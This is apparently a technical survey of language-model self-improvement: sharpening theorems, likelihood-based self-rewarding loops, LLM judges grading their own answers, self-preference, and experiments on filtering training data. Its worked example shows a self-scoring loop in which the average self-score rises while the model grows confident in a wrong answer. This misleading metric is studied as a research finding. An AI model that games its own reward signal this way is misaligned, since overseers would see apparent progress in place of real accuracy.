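In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept the theorem but argue that a model can become more accurate without gaining information. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives six different wrong answers 10% of the time each. Its most common answer is the right one, so training that moves all the probability to that answer makes the model answer this question correctly every time. Huang and colleagues use the term "sharpening" for training that concentrates a model's probability on answers it already favours.

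The gain from self-scoring is computational, because a language model writes one token at a time and the most likely first word may not begin the most likely answer. Suppose a model starts with "The" 60% of the time and then splits evenly among ten continuations, so that each answer has a probability of 6%. The other 40% of the time, it starts with "Because" and finishes the same way nine times in ten, which gives that answer a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, starts with "The" and misses the most likely answer.

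Finding a model's most likely answer is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method works in every case, but computing the likelihood of a given answer is easy. A developer can therefore generate many answers, keep the most likely one and train the model on it. This way, the search is done once, during training, instead of each time the model is used.

### What the sharpening theorems require

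For their proofs, Huang and colleagues use log-likelihood as the self-score. They count a model as sharpened if it gives the starting model's likeliest answer a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a share ε of prompts. The difficulty depends on a coverage coefficient:

C = average over prompts of 1 / (probability of the likeliest answer)

If the most likely answer has a probability of 2% for every prompt, C is 50. A few hard prompts can dominate the average. If 1% of prompts have a most likely answer with a probability of one in 100,000, those prompts alone add 1,000 to C.

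Fine-tuning on the best of N samples succeeds when N is on the order of C/ε, and the total number of samples grows as C/ε². Both depend on C because a filter can keep the likeliest answer only if the model writes it. If that answer has a probability of 2%, a batch of 150 samples includes it about 95% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, methods that only draw a fixed number of samples per prompt and read their likelihoods cannot do much better. Adjusting the number of samples to each prompt reduces the growth in total samples from 1/ε² to 1/ε.

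With reinforcement learning, a method similar to DPO needs only two responses per prompt, but the most likely answer must be more probable than every other by some fixed factor, and the method needs more samples as that margin narrows. A version that explores unfamiliar responses can avoid depending on coverage. For one simplified class of models, exploration reduces the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial in the number of features, so the method can reach a favoured answer that the starting model would almost never write.

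Coverage always refers to the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, whether or not it is correct. Huang and colleagues tested how often that answer is correct by drawing 50 samples per prompt on mathematics, logic and science questions and keeping the most likely one. This was more accurate than ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, but not always more accurate than greedy decoding.

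They then fine-tuned on the most likely samples for four promising combinations. At the best checkpoint, accuracy was between 1.8% and 19.2% higher than with greedy decoding, so training can capture some of the gain, at least in favourable cases. In other cases, drawing more samples sometimes made answers worse, either because a weak model's likelihoods predicted correctness poorly or because the most likely response was too short to contain the necessary reasoning.

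### A guarantee for repeated self-scoring

In the sharpening theorems, the starting model remains the scorer throughout. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, let the scorer change. Each round rewards responses by their log-likelihood under the current model, and the newly trained model then becomes both generator and scorer. The theorem concerns the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own likeliest answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. After T rounds with n samples each, that share is at most of the order of

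(1 / (γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here κ is the starting model's coverage coefficient, c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives its most likely answer on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. Both c and γ must be above zero, and the class of models must contain the ideal result of training.

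Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition makes up for a poor starting model, because the term containing κ shrinks exponentially with T. Under their own definitions, however, repetition can lower the bound by at most half. Because c covers the starting model too, κ can never exceed 1/c, so the term containing κ is never larger than the one beside it. A poor starting model makes c small, and c remains in the bound however many rounds follow.

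The guarantee is also about confidence rather than correctness. A model that has become certain of a wrong answer satisfies it.

The theorem also doesn't cover the self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues, despite the similar name. Their scorer is a prompted judge, and its grades need not follow log-likelihood. For example, the judge may give 5 points to a response the model rarely writes and 2 points to one it writes often.

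Log-likelihood also depends on wording. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, in six equally common wordings, and a wrong answer 40% of the time, always in the same words. The wrong response is then four times as likely as any single correct one and gets the highest self-score, even though most responses are correct. A majority vote on the final answers would avoid this error.

### The likelihood update, worked through

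Each round of the loop looks for the distribution q that maximizes the average of log pₜ under q, minus β times the KL divergence of q from pₜ. Written out as sums over all possible answers, the objective is

Σ q log pₜ − β Σ q log(q / pₜ) = −β Σ q log(q / pₜ^(1+1/β))

Apart from a constant, the right-hand side is −β times the KL divergence of q from the distribution proportional to pₜ^(1+1/β). KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best choice is

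pₜ₊₁ ∝ pₜ^(1+1/β)

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) calls this the power distribution, because each round raises every probability to a power and rescales them to add up to 1. With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, each with a single wording, and the model slightly prefers a wrong one.

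| Round | Right answer | Favoured wrong answer | Other wrong answer | Average self-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.150 | −1.01 |
| 1 | 0.416 | 0.526 | 0.058 | −0.87 |
| 2 | 0.381 | 0.611 | 0.008 | −0.71 |
| 3 | 0.280 | 0.719 | 0.000 | −0.59 |
| 4 | 0.132 | 0.868 | 0.000 | −0.39 |

The right answer gains probability at first, because the least likely answer loses most of its probability to the other two. By the second round the least likely answer has little left to lose, and the right answer starts losing probability to the favoured wrong answer. The average self-score rises in every round, so developers watching only that number would see what looked like steady progress.

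Changing β changes only the speed of the loop. With β = 10, the power is 1.1 per round, and the loop needs about 22 rounds to move as far as it does in three rounds with β = 1. The theorem of Fu and colleagues applies when β is small, at most of the order of 1/√n. With n = 10,000 samples, β is then about 0.01 and the power is roughly 100, so most of the sharpening happens in a single round.

If the right answer starts as the most likely one, the loop converges on it. Suppose it starts with probability a and every other answer starts with probability at most b, where b < a. After t rounds with β = 1, the ratio of any other answer's probability to the right one's is at most (b/a)^(2^t), which goes to zero, so with finitely many answers the right answer's probability goes to 1. In the example, swapping the 0.45 and 0.40 gives the right answer a lead of five percentage points, which is enough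 to raise its probability to 0.526, 0.611 and 0.719 in the first three rounds.

A prompted judge could reverse the model's preference. If the judge scored the right answer one point higher than the other two, a single round with β = 1 would raise that answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.64. A judge that preferred a wrong answer would raise that answer's probability in the same way, so the gain depends on how closely the judge's grades match the truth.

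### Which prompts gain and which lose

Likelihood-based self-scoring improves accuracy on prompts where the right answer is already the most likely one but the model often gives another. It eventually lowers accuracy on prompts where a wrong answer is the most likely but the right one still has a reasonable chance. Accuracy changes little on prompts where the model is already nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

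A prompt set usually contains both kinds. Suppose that on 40% of prompts the right answer starts with probability 0.45 and a wrong answer with 0.40, and that these probabilities are swapped on the other 60%. Overall accuracy starts at 42%, rises to 47% after two rounds, and then falls towards 40%, the share of prompts on which the starting model's most likely answer was right. A majority vote over enough of the starting model's answers would reach the same 40% with no training.

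Accuracy can still fall in this way even if self-score correlated well with correctness before training. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) samples responses from the sharpened distribution and defines the self-reward gap as the average log-likelihood of the correct ones minus that of the incorrect ones, both measured under the starting model. As the total power increases, accuracy P changes at the rate P(1 − P) times this gap, so accuracy falls when the gap is negative. Tomihari and Sato give a more general version, in which the gain depends on the covariance between true reward and self-score.

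In the example with three answers, the gap starts at +0.16 because the unlikely third answer pulls down the average for wrong answers. The gap falls to −0.01 when the total power reaches 2, and to −0.10 at 4. A developer would need to keep measuring the gap against correct answers as training proceeds.

Majority-vote rewards behave in much the same way. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that if the majority answer stays the same from round to round and training keeps raising its probability, that probability goes to 1. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, using a reward based on its own confidence. The model's answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it already preferred.

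The calculation treats each prompt separately, but all prompts share the model's parameters, so training on one prompt can improve answers to others. When He and colleagues trained on single problems for which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, the model's answers to two problems outside the training data still went from wrong to right.

Sharing parameters can also do harm, even when most of the model's initial preferences are correct. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) studies many two-answer problems whose answers depend partly on one shared parameter. With N problems, the parameters specific to each problem receive 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives signal from all of them. If N is large enough, a small chance imbalance towards one answer grows before the individual problems settle, and the model ends up giving that answer to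 every problem.

In one of Ding's simulations, the initial majority was right on 80% of problems, and accuracy fell to chance above a threshold of about 536 problems. Simulated models that began with more than about 79% confidence in their preferred answers never collapsed, but confidence gave less protection in a real network. A small transformer collapsed in 17 of 42 runs, even though the theory predicted almost no risk.

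### Whether selection needs an outside signal

*Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model cannot reliably separate good data from bad using its own preferences, even with a second model as a checker. It calls for a signal from outside the model that follows from the model's actions and is hard to manipulate. In the experiment, three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model wrote code to free storage space in simulated computer networks, and training kept only the attempts that gained space.

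In separate tests, the copy that trained on all its past successes went from 5.2 to 25.6 gigabytes gained per run. Another copy, which trained only on its best-performing earlier datasets, rose to 19.1 gigabytes and then fell to 9.5. Both copies had an equally external signal, so an external signal alone does not keep a loop stable. The experiment also cannot show that such a signal is necessary, because no copy trained without one.

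The sharpening results contradict the strongest form of the argument, since a model whose likeliest answers are mostly right can become more accurate using only its own likelihoods. They support the narrower claim that likelihoods cannot be used to identify which of those answers are wrong, because the update treats a right answer and a wrong answer identically if both have probability 0.45. A judge made by prompting the same model can tell them apart only if its grades contain information about correctness that the likelihoods do not.

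## Measurements of how well models judge their own answers

Researchers can test, without any training, whether a model's grades help identify correct answers. They have a model answer questions with known answers, use a judge to filter the responses, and compare accuracy before and after filtering.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, named this difference the generation-verification gap. It is the average quality of a model's answers after a judge has filtered them, minus their average quality before. If a share a of the model's answers are right, and φ and ψ are again the shares of right and wrong answers that the filter keeps, the gap is

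aφ / (aφ + (1 − a)ψ) − a

The gap between the accuracy of the kept answers and the accuracy of all the answers is positive only if the judge keeps right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. If a model is right 60% of the time, and as a judge keeps 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, about 69% of the kept answers are right, so the gap is about 9 percentage points.

A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also defined a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest possible gain on that question.

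They measured both on base models (models without instruction training) from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and graded each answer once. The main tests used two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. With nearly every grading method, the smallest models and Llama-2 7B had no positive gap, although they solved some of the problems. When larger models reasoned in writing before giving a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute, but the raw gap did not.

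The gains were modest. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model gained 2.1 to 2.5 points with each of three grading methods, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. The most common score was 10 out of 10 for every model, so a lenient cut-off would have removed very few answers.

The gain from filtering depended more on the task than on the grading method. On the factual questions in Natural Questions, the same Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering improved that by less than one percentage point. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles it solved 9%, and filtering added 17 points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing on Sudoku, even though checking a grid is much easier than filling one in. Song and colleagues suspect that most models had seen worked checks of mathematics, but not of Sudoku, during pre-training.

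They also varied the generator and the judge separately. The gap grew as the judge became more capable, but shrank as the generator did, because better generators make errors that are harder to spot. When a model judges its own answers, making it more capable has both effects, which work against each other.

### Reasoning models, and judges from other families

Those models date from 2024 or earlier and had no reasoning training. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the measurement on nine benchmarks with 37 open models, including some trained to reason at length. Its measure, verifier gain, is the same gap for answers that are either right or wrong.

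A judge's accuracy can be a poor guide to this gain. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. A judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate, but filtering with it changes nothing. A judge that accepts 80% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones is only 81% accurate, yet 98.6% of the answers it accepts are right. To test whether verifier gain predicts real improvements, Lu and colleagues had 12 models resample up to ten times until a judge accepted an answer. Predicted and actual gains correlated well across all 144 pairings of solver and judge.

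Models gained least from judging themselves, somewhat more from judges in the same family, and most from judges in other families. Better solvers did not gain more from judging themselves. They were more likely than weaker solvers to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

Reasoning training strengthened this pattern. It made the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models better solvers but raised their false-positive rates on their own answers and lowered their gains from self-judging. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model that has checked its work while solving a problem has probably removed most of the errors it can catch. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. This explanation also fits the more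 hopeful results of Song and colleagues.

Part of the advantage of judging other families' answers may come from the answers rather than the judge. A strong model judging other families mostly grades weaker solvers, which make more errors and, according to Song and colleagues' results, more obvious ones. Lu and colleagues come closer to isolating the judge's effect by measuring how similar two models' solutions are. Across 108 pairings between families, judges accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. This is a correlation, and two strong models may write similar solutions because both are usually right. Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit from changing family, but their models judged fixed statements rather than each other's answers.

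Mathematics and logic puzzles again produced larger gains than factual questions. A judge can check a Sudoku grid row by row, but checking the year a treaty was signed requires knowing the year.

### Judging as solving the problem again

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turn the treaty case into a general model of judges that have no reference answer. Such a judge works out its own answer and accepts a response if it matches. Let c be the probability that the judge's own answer is right and k the number of possible answers. The model assumes that the judge solves the problem independently of the response and that its errors are spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong answers.

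The judge therefore accepts a right response with probability c. It accepts a wrong response only if it makes the same mistake, which has probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). Chen and colleagues measure how well the judge separates the two by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, it equals ½(1 + acceptance of right answers − acceptance of wrong ones), so

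AUC = ½ (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)) = ½ + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

AUC exceeds 0.5 only if c, the share of questions the judge solves, exceeds 1/k, the success rate of a random guess among k options. With four options, a judge that solves 60% of the questions has an AUC of 0.73. In free text, independent errors almost never coincide, so k is effectively infinite and the AUC is (1 + c)/2, or 0.80 for the same judge.

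If judge and generator tend to make the same mistakes, the acceptance rate for wrong answers rises to some higher value ρ, and

AUC = ½ (1 + c − ρ)

The first formula then gives an upper limit. A model must solve problems more often than chance to be a useful judge, but this is not sufficient, because ρ may be as large as c.

A model that scores its own answers by solving the question again accepts each answer with exactly the probability that it gives that answer. In the earlier example, the right answer had probability 0.40 and the two wrong ones had 0.45 and 0.15. That makes ρ 0.375 and the AUC 0.51, whereas the AUC would be 0.55 if errors were spread evenly. Filtering squares each probability and then rescales, which is the same as one round of sharpening with β = 1, so this kind of judge adds no information beyond the model's own likelihoods.

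Chen and colleagues tested the upper limit on answers written by Claude Haiku, using Claude Sonnet and Haiku itself as judges. They estimated c by having each judge answer the questions without help.

| Task | Judge | Share solved (c) | Predicted limit on AUC | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, 5 options | Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual questions, free text | Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 |
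| Factual questions, free text | Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| Graduate science, 4 options | Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| Graduate science, 4 options | Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 |

The limit held in four of five cases. The exception is one of the two science results, which are both less reliable because they include only one answer per question. Their AUCs compare right answers to some questions with wrong answers to others, so a judge can score above 0.5 by recognizing easy questions, without reading the answers. On the factual questions, this effect raised Sonnet's AUC from 0.735 to 0.855. Chen and colleagues add that Haiku may be better at judging answers than at solving questions, because the reasoning in a response can help it find the answer.

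The factual results bear most directly on self-scoring. Haiku solved more of the questions than Sonnet did, but was worse than Sonnet at judging the answers Haiku had written. Errors shared between Haiku's answers and its judgments would produce this result, but so would random noise in its scores.

Four judges from other developers showed broadly the same pattern. Their AUCs were 0.31 to 0.57 in mathematics, where they solved 8–21% of the problems, and 0.67 to 0.80 on factual questions. Two of them solved 37% and 42% of the science questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but had AUCs of 0.48 and 0.47 on those questions.

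A published benchmark score can badly overstate c. Sonnet was right on 84% of the science questions it finished answering but only 63% of all the questions, because it often ran out of space on ones it couldn't solve. It solved 55% of a newer, less familiar set of similar questions.

The model applies to questions with a single right answer and a judge that has no rubric or outside evidence. A judge may be able to reject a physics answer for having the wrong units without solving the problem. Still, reference answers help. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six judges rate answers known to be correct. The judges gave them 4 or 5 out of 5 in 73.3% of cases without seeing the correct answer, and in 97.5% when they could see it.

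### A model's own false positives

The errors that matter most in a self-scoring loop are wrong answers that look right. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, collected such errors in code. MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extended version adds about 100 more to each. Zhang counted a program as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the added ones. In an exploratory study, two recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, graded their own programs.

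DeepSeek's AUC for separating its false positives from its correct programs was 0.617 (95% interval 0.555 to 0.679), and MiMo's was 0.639 (0.590 to 0.690). Both are above chance but weak, and they may overstate how well the models judge their own programs. About four in five of the false positives came from tasks for which the sample contained no correct program, so the models may have been separating tasks with poor tests from other tasks rather than wrong programs from correct ones.

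The same judges did much better on false positives from a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, with AUCs of 0.894 for DeepSeek and 0.786 for MiMo. Zhang warns against taking the difference as evidence that models are especially bad at finding their own mistakes, because the two sets of programs are different. The large models' errors may be harder for any judge to find.

Zhang also had each large model grade the other's programs as well as its own, so that both judged the same items. On DeepSeek's programs, MiMo's AUC was 0.025 lower than DeepSeek's own, with an interval from 0.090 lower to 0.040 higher. On MiMo's programs, DeepSeek's AUC was 0.048 lower than MiMo's own, and that interval also included zero. All four AUCs lay between 0.592 and 0.639. A difference in ability between the judges could still hide a penalty for judging one's own work. But most of the difficulty came from the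 programs rather than from which model judged them, so replacing a self-judge with an equally strong outside judge would have helped little here.

### Fair and unfair self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above other text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that models can recognize their own text and tend to favour it.

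A model's preference for its own answers may be entirely fair if, for example, it prefers them in 65% of comparisons and an answer key also ranks them higher in 65%. The preference is unfair when the model favours its own answer over one of equal or better quality. The clearest test uses only wrong answers, and compares how often a model accepts its own with how often an equally capable judge accepts the same ones. Zhang's exchange of programs is close to this design, and showed no clear effect.

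In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues used a second judge in place of an answer key. If one of the two student models were better, both judges would tend to prefer it, and their average score would reflect that preference. The 23.6% bias they found for one pair of models is therefore hard to explain by a difference in quality that both judges can detect. It could still result from the judges applying different criteria for a good response, and the comparison can't show which judge is more accurate.

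Recognizing an author's style is only one possible cause of self-preference. Zhang reviews work by Mahbub and Feng (2025), who altered responses to disguise their authorship. Self-preference fell at first but came back as they removed more of the differences in style, which suggests that judges also favour content they agree with. Guey and Bougault (2026) found no self-preference when models judged revisions of their own drafts that a verifier had already confirmed.

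Zhang also told the judges who had written the code, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. DeepSeek became relatively harsher on its own false positives when the claim of authorship was true, and relatively more lenient when the same claim was false. The claims had no detectable effect on MiMo, and neither judge favored its own work. DeepSeek may have responded to whether the claim was true, or the claim may have affected its judgments of the two sets of programs differently.

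A model that judges answers by re-solving each problem will accept its own wrong answers when it repeats the original mistake, even if it does not recognize or favour its own work. Favouritism and repeated mistakes both put the same false answers into the training data, but hiding the author's name or rewriting the style would remove only the favouritism.

### Judgments with no answer key

Developers most want machine judges for work that has no answer key, but that is also where their judgment is hardest to measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on one such task, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. It measures agreement with experienced researchers instead of correctness.

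Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and four researchers from a group of ten scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first, researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% among revised preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and they estimate that other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time.

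The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, and the other 18 models were within the range expected from chance. With 92 pairs, chance produces a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the best of 19 models with firm preferences unrelated to the labels would typically score close to 60% too. Fable 5's improvement with longer reasoning is better evidence of some real ability. Its agreement rose from 48% to 60% when it compared pairs, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. None of the other four models tested this way improved in both formats.

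Some of the failures would matter in a data filter. Reversing the order of two proposals changed models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, even though the rubric warned against this. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points. A filter with this bias would select responses that follow the prompt closely over responses with better ideas.

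The labels in *TASTE* are opinions rather than research results, so a model that disagrees with them could occasionally be right. The researchers had only about six minutes per proposal before the discussions, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about the benchmark objected that neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with quick expert judgment, which is roughly what a developer would want from a judge grading thousands of responses.

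### What a fixed test set cannot predict

A judge's accuracy is measured on one set of answers, and training a model on the answers the judge accepts changes that set. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. After filtering, 82% of the answers are right. Suppose the model then learns to reproduce the kept answers exactly. If the judge's errors are random, a second round of filtering raises the share of right answers to 95%. If the judge gives an answer the same verdict every time, the second round removes nothing and the share stays at 82%. Its false-positive rate has risen from 20% to 100%, because every remaining wrong answer is one it already accepted. The original test can't distinguish these two cases, because both judges would get the same score on it.

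The generator also improves, and its new errors may differ from those in the test. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on mathematics answers from older models, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and tested them on answers from newer models, which solved 42–50%. All nine combinations of judge model and training method did 0.9 to 6.2 points worse on the newer answers. Training on the newer models' answers improved the judges by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The newer answers had not been selected for high scores from the judge, whereas answers in a self-scoring loop would be.

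In a small pilot by Chen and colleagues, a judge with a higher AUC did not lead to higher final accuracy. An optimizer repeatedly rewrote the instructions given to a frozen model and kept each new version only if a judge approved it. On factual questions, a judge with an AUC of 0.735 approved no harmful changes, while a judge with an AUC of 0.620 approved a third of the harmful ones. Yet final accuracy was 82.5% with the better judge, 84.2% with the worse one and 87.5% when the optimizer accepted changes at random. The better judge had also rejected 44% of the useful changes. Each method had only three runs, so these differences in final accuracy may be noise.

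## Experiments comparing cut-offs and scorers

A scorer's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how well it filters, so some researchers test the filter directly. They train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered or randomly chosen data, then compare the results. Filtering has produced large gains in some of these experiments and none in others, and the outcome seems to depend a lot on who wrote the text being filtered.

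### Filtering human-written and self-written answers

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, reported one of the clearest gains. They took 502,133 human-written passages from web pages and had a language model write an instruction that each passage would answer.

The scorer was an earlier version of the model being trained. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model on 3,200 human-written examples and had it grade every instruction–passage pair on a five-point scale. They trained a second model on the highest-graded pairs plus the 3,200 examples, and had it grade all the pairs again. They used the second set of grades to choose the final training data.

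| Cut-off | Pairs kept | Acceptance rate | KL divergence (nats) | Average instruction length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 502,133 | 100% | 0 | 352 |
| 4 | 195,043 | 39% | 0.95 | 206 |
| 4.5 | 41,821 | 8% | 2.49 | 115 |

Li and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter models on samples of increasing size from each set, and GPT-4 compared their answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate rose with more high-scoring pairs but not with more unfiltered ones. Li and colleagues used the strictest set for their final models. Filtering also changed the kind of instruction in the data. At the strictest cut-off, the average instruction was a third as long as in the full pool.

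These gains came from a mediocre scorer. One of the researchers labelled 250 pairs by hand and rated 20% of them as high quality. Of the pairs that the second model selected, 52% were high quality, compared with 88% of those that GPT-4 selected. The second model also missed more than half of the high-quality pairs. However, when Li and colleagues trained models on 100 pairs from each selector, the win rate was 37.7% with the second model's selections and 41.0% with GPT-4's, a difference close to the margin of error.

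Yuan and colleagues found no gain from filtering answers their model had written. They also started with 3,200 human-written examples from the same public dataset. Their model wrote answers to new prompts and graded them, and they added the 11,254 answers that scored 5 out of 5 to the human-written examples. In head-to-head comparisons with a model trained only on the human-written examples, the new model won 29% of the time and lost 30%. None of the other mixing proportions they tried did better.

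Inaccurate scoring may be partly responsible. Yuan and colleagues tested their starting model on a separate set of human-written answers that people had ranked. The answers it scored 5 were people's first choice 41.5% of the time. Random choice would have picked the favourite about 35% of the time, since there were 2.85 answers per prompt on average. The model was much better at comparing two answers, agreeing with people on 79% of pairs. That may help explain why its scores did improve training when they were used to build preference pairs.

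But a weak scorer cannot be the whole explanation, because the backtranslation scorer was weak too. Yuan and colleagues tried the backtranslation rubric on their own ranked answers, and it agreed with people on only 26.6% of pairs, compared with 65.1% for their own rubric. The test was somewhat unfair to the backtranslation rubric, which penalizes text that reads like a blog post or a forum reply. That rule is useful for sorting web pages but has little relevance to chat answers.

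A more likely explanation is that backtranslation selects from human-written text. A web passage can contain facts and explanations that the model has not learned, so even a filter that is often wrong lets in outside information. Answers the model writes itself add no new information, so they help only if the scorer can identify the good ones. This explanation is an inference, because neither experiment tested it and the two used different base models and graded different kinds of text.

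In Li and colleagues' experiments, filtered web pairs alone did no better than the human-written examples alone. The large gains came from combining the two.

### Choosing among answers and choosing among questions

Two experiments by Feng and colleagues are relevant to this explanation. In the first, they trained a small transformer on 200,000 examples to calculate the five eigenvalues of 5-by-5 matrices. They counted an answer as correct if its total error was less than 1% of the eigenvalues' total size.

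The transformer's single best guess was correct 20.2% of the time. Feng and colleagues then used beam search, which follows many partial answers at once and keeps the most probable, to obtain 50 candidates for each matrix. At least one candidate was correct for 60.4% of the matrices, but the most probable candidate was correct for only 19.2%, slightly less than the single best guess. The model often produced a correct answer that its own probabilities did not rank first.

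Feng and colleagues generated up to 10 million solutions, filtered them with outside checkers of varying reliability, and trained new transformers from scratch. Training on 10 million unfiltered solutions, 50 times as many examples as the original model had seen, still produced a worse model than the original. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model matched the original when the checker kept all the correct solutions and about 54% of the wrong ones, so a fairly poor checker was enough to match it, provided the checker's mistakes were random.

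The second experiment used news summaries. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, on one eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries. The fine-tuned model then wrote one summary for every article in the collection. They compared four ways of choosing which summaries to train on:

- the most word overlap with the professional summary, which requires the human answer
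- the lowest perplexity under the Llama 2 model that wrote the summaries
- the lowest perplexity under a fine-tuned Llama 3 model
- random choice

Perplexity is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. Selecting by overlap worked best, and when Feng and colleagues kept only the top eighth, the resulting model did better than one trained on every professional summary in the collection. Llama 2's own selections also produced a model better than the original. Llama 3's selections did about as well as random ones, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries.

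Self-selection failed on the eigenvalue task but succeeded on news summaries. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model was selecting. In the eigenvalue task, it selected among several answers to the same question. The news task had only one summary per article, so the model was in effect selecting articles, most of which it had not been trained on. Those articles added new information, as the web passages did in backtranslation. Llama 2 could identify the articles that were easy for it to summarize, and its summaries of those were presumably better than average.

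### Why a stronger model can be a worse filter

A model that writes good summaries may still be bad at sorting another model's. Suppose Llama 3 keeps 25% of Llama 2's good summaries and 25% of its bad ones. It has done no better than chance. If Llama 2 keeps 30% of its own good summaries and 20% of its bad ones, it is the better filter.

Perplexity makes such a result more likely because it measures how closely a text matches what the scoring model would write. Llama 3 might give an accurate summary high perplexity just because Llama 2 phrases things differently. Style differences affect Llama 2's perplexity less, so it better indicates how confident Llama 2 was about each article.

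According to Feng and colleagues' theory, a filter's value depends on how well the generator matches the truth, how well the filter matches the truth, and how closely the generator and filter match each other. Using a stronger model as the filter improves only the filter's match with the truth, and may reduce its match with the generator. They also found that the breakdown point, calculated from each filter's selections before any training, predicted which filter would work best. Calculating it requires reference answers for at least a sample of the data.

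The result comes from one pair of models and one simple score, with quality measured by word overlap, so it does not show that self-scoring is generally better. Lu and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they prompted models to check answers for correctness, and judges from other model families produced the largest gains. A prompted Llama 3 judge might have filtered the summaries well.

*Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compared scorers over four rounds of training. In one loop, a separate reward model chose preference pairs from five responses to each prompt. In another, the model being trained judged its own responses. Both loops started from the same two base models. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, with an adjustment for length.

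The separate reward models raised the win rate of a Mistral model from 6.6% to 11.6% and that of a Llama 3 model from 5.4% to 14.2%. Self-judging raised the Mistral model's win rate to 26.1% and the Llama 3 model's to 24.8%. However, the self-judging models had first trained on 18,000 answers by GPT-4 Turbo, and Dong and colleagues mention no such step for the others. The self-judging models already had win rates of about 20% after one round, so much of their advantage may have come from GPT-4 Turbo's answers rather than from their own judgments.

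### How researchers set the cut-off

A fixed cut-off stops filtering outputs once the model has learned to pass it, and one early solution was to raise the cut-off during training. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (2023), Gulcehre and colleagues had a translation model write a large set of translations and a fixed reward model score them. They trained the translation model on the translations above a cut-off, then raised the cut-off and trained again on the smaller, higher-scoring set. After several such steps, the improved model could write a new set. This schedule gets several training steps from each round of generation, which takes a lot of compute, but the later steps rely on the highest scores, where a scorer's errors can do the most damage.

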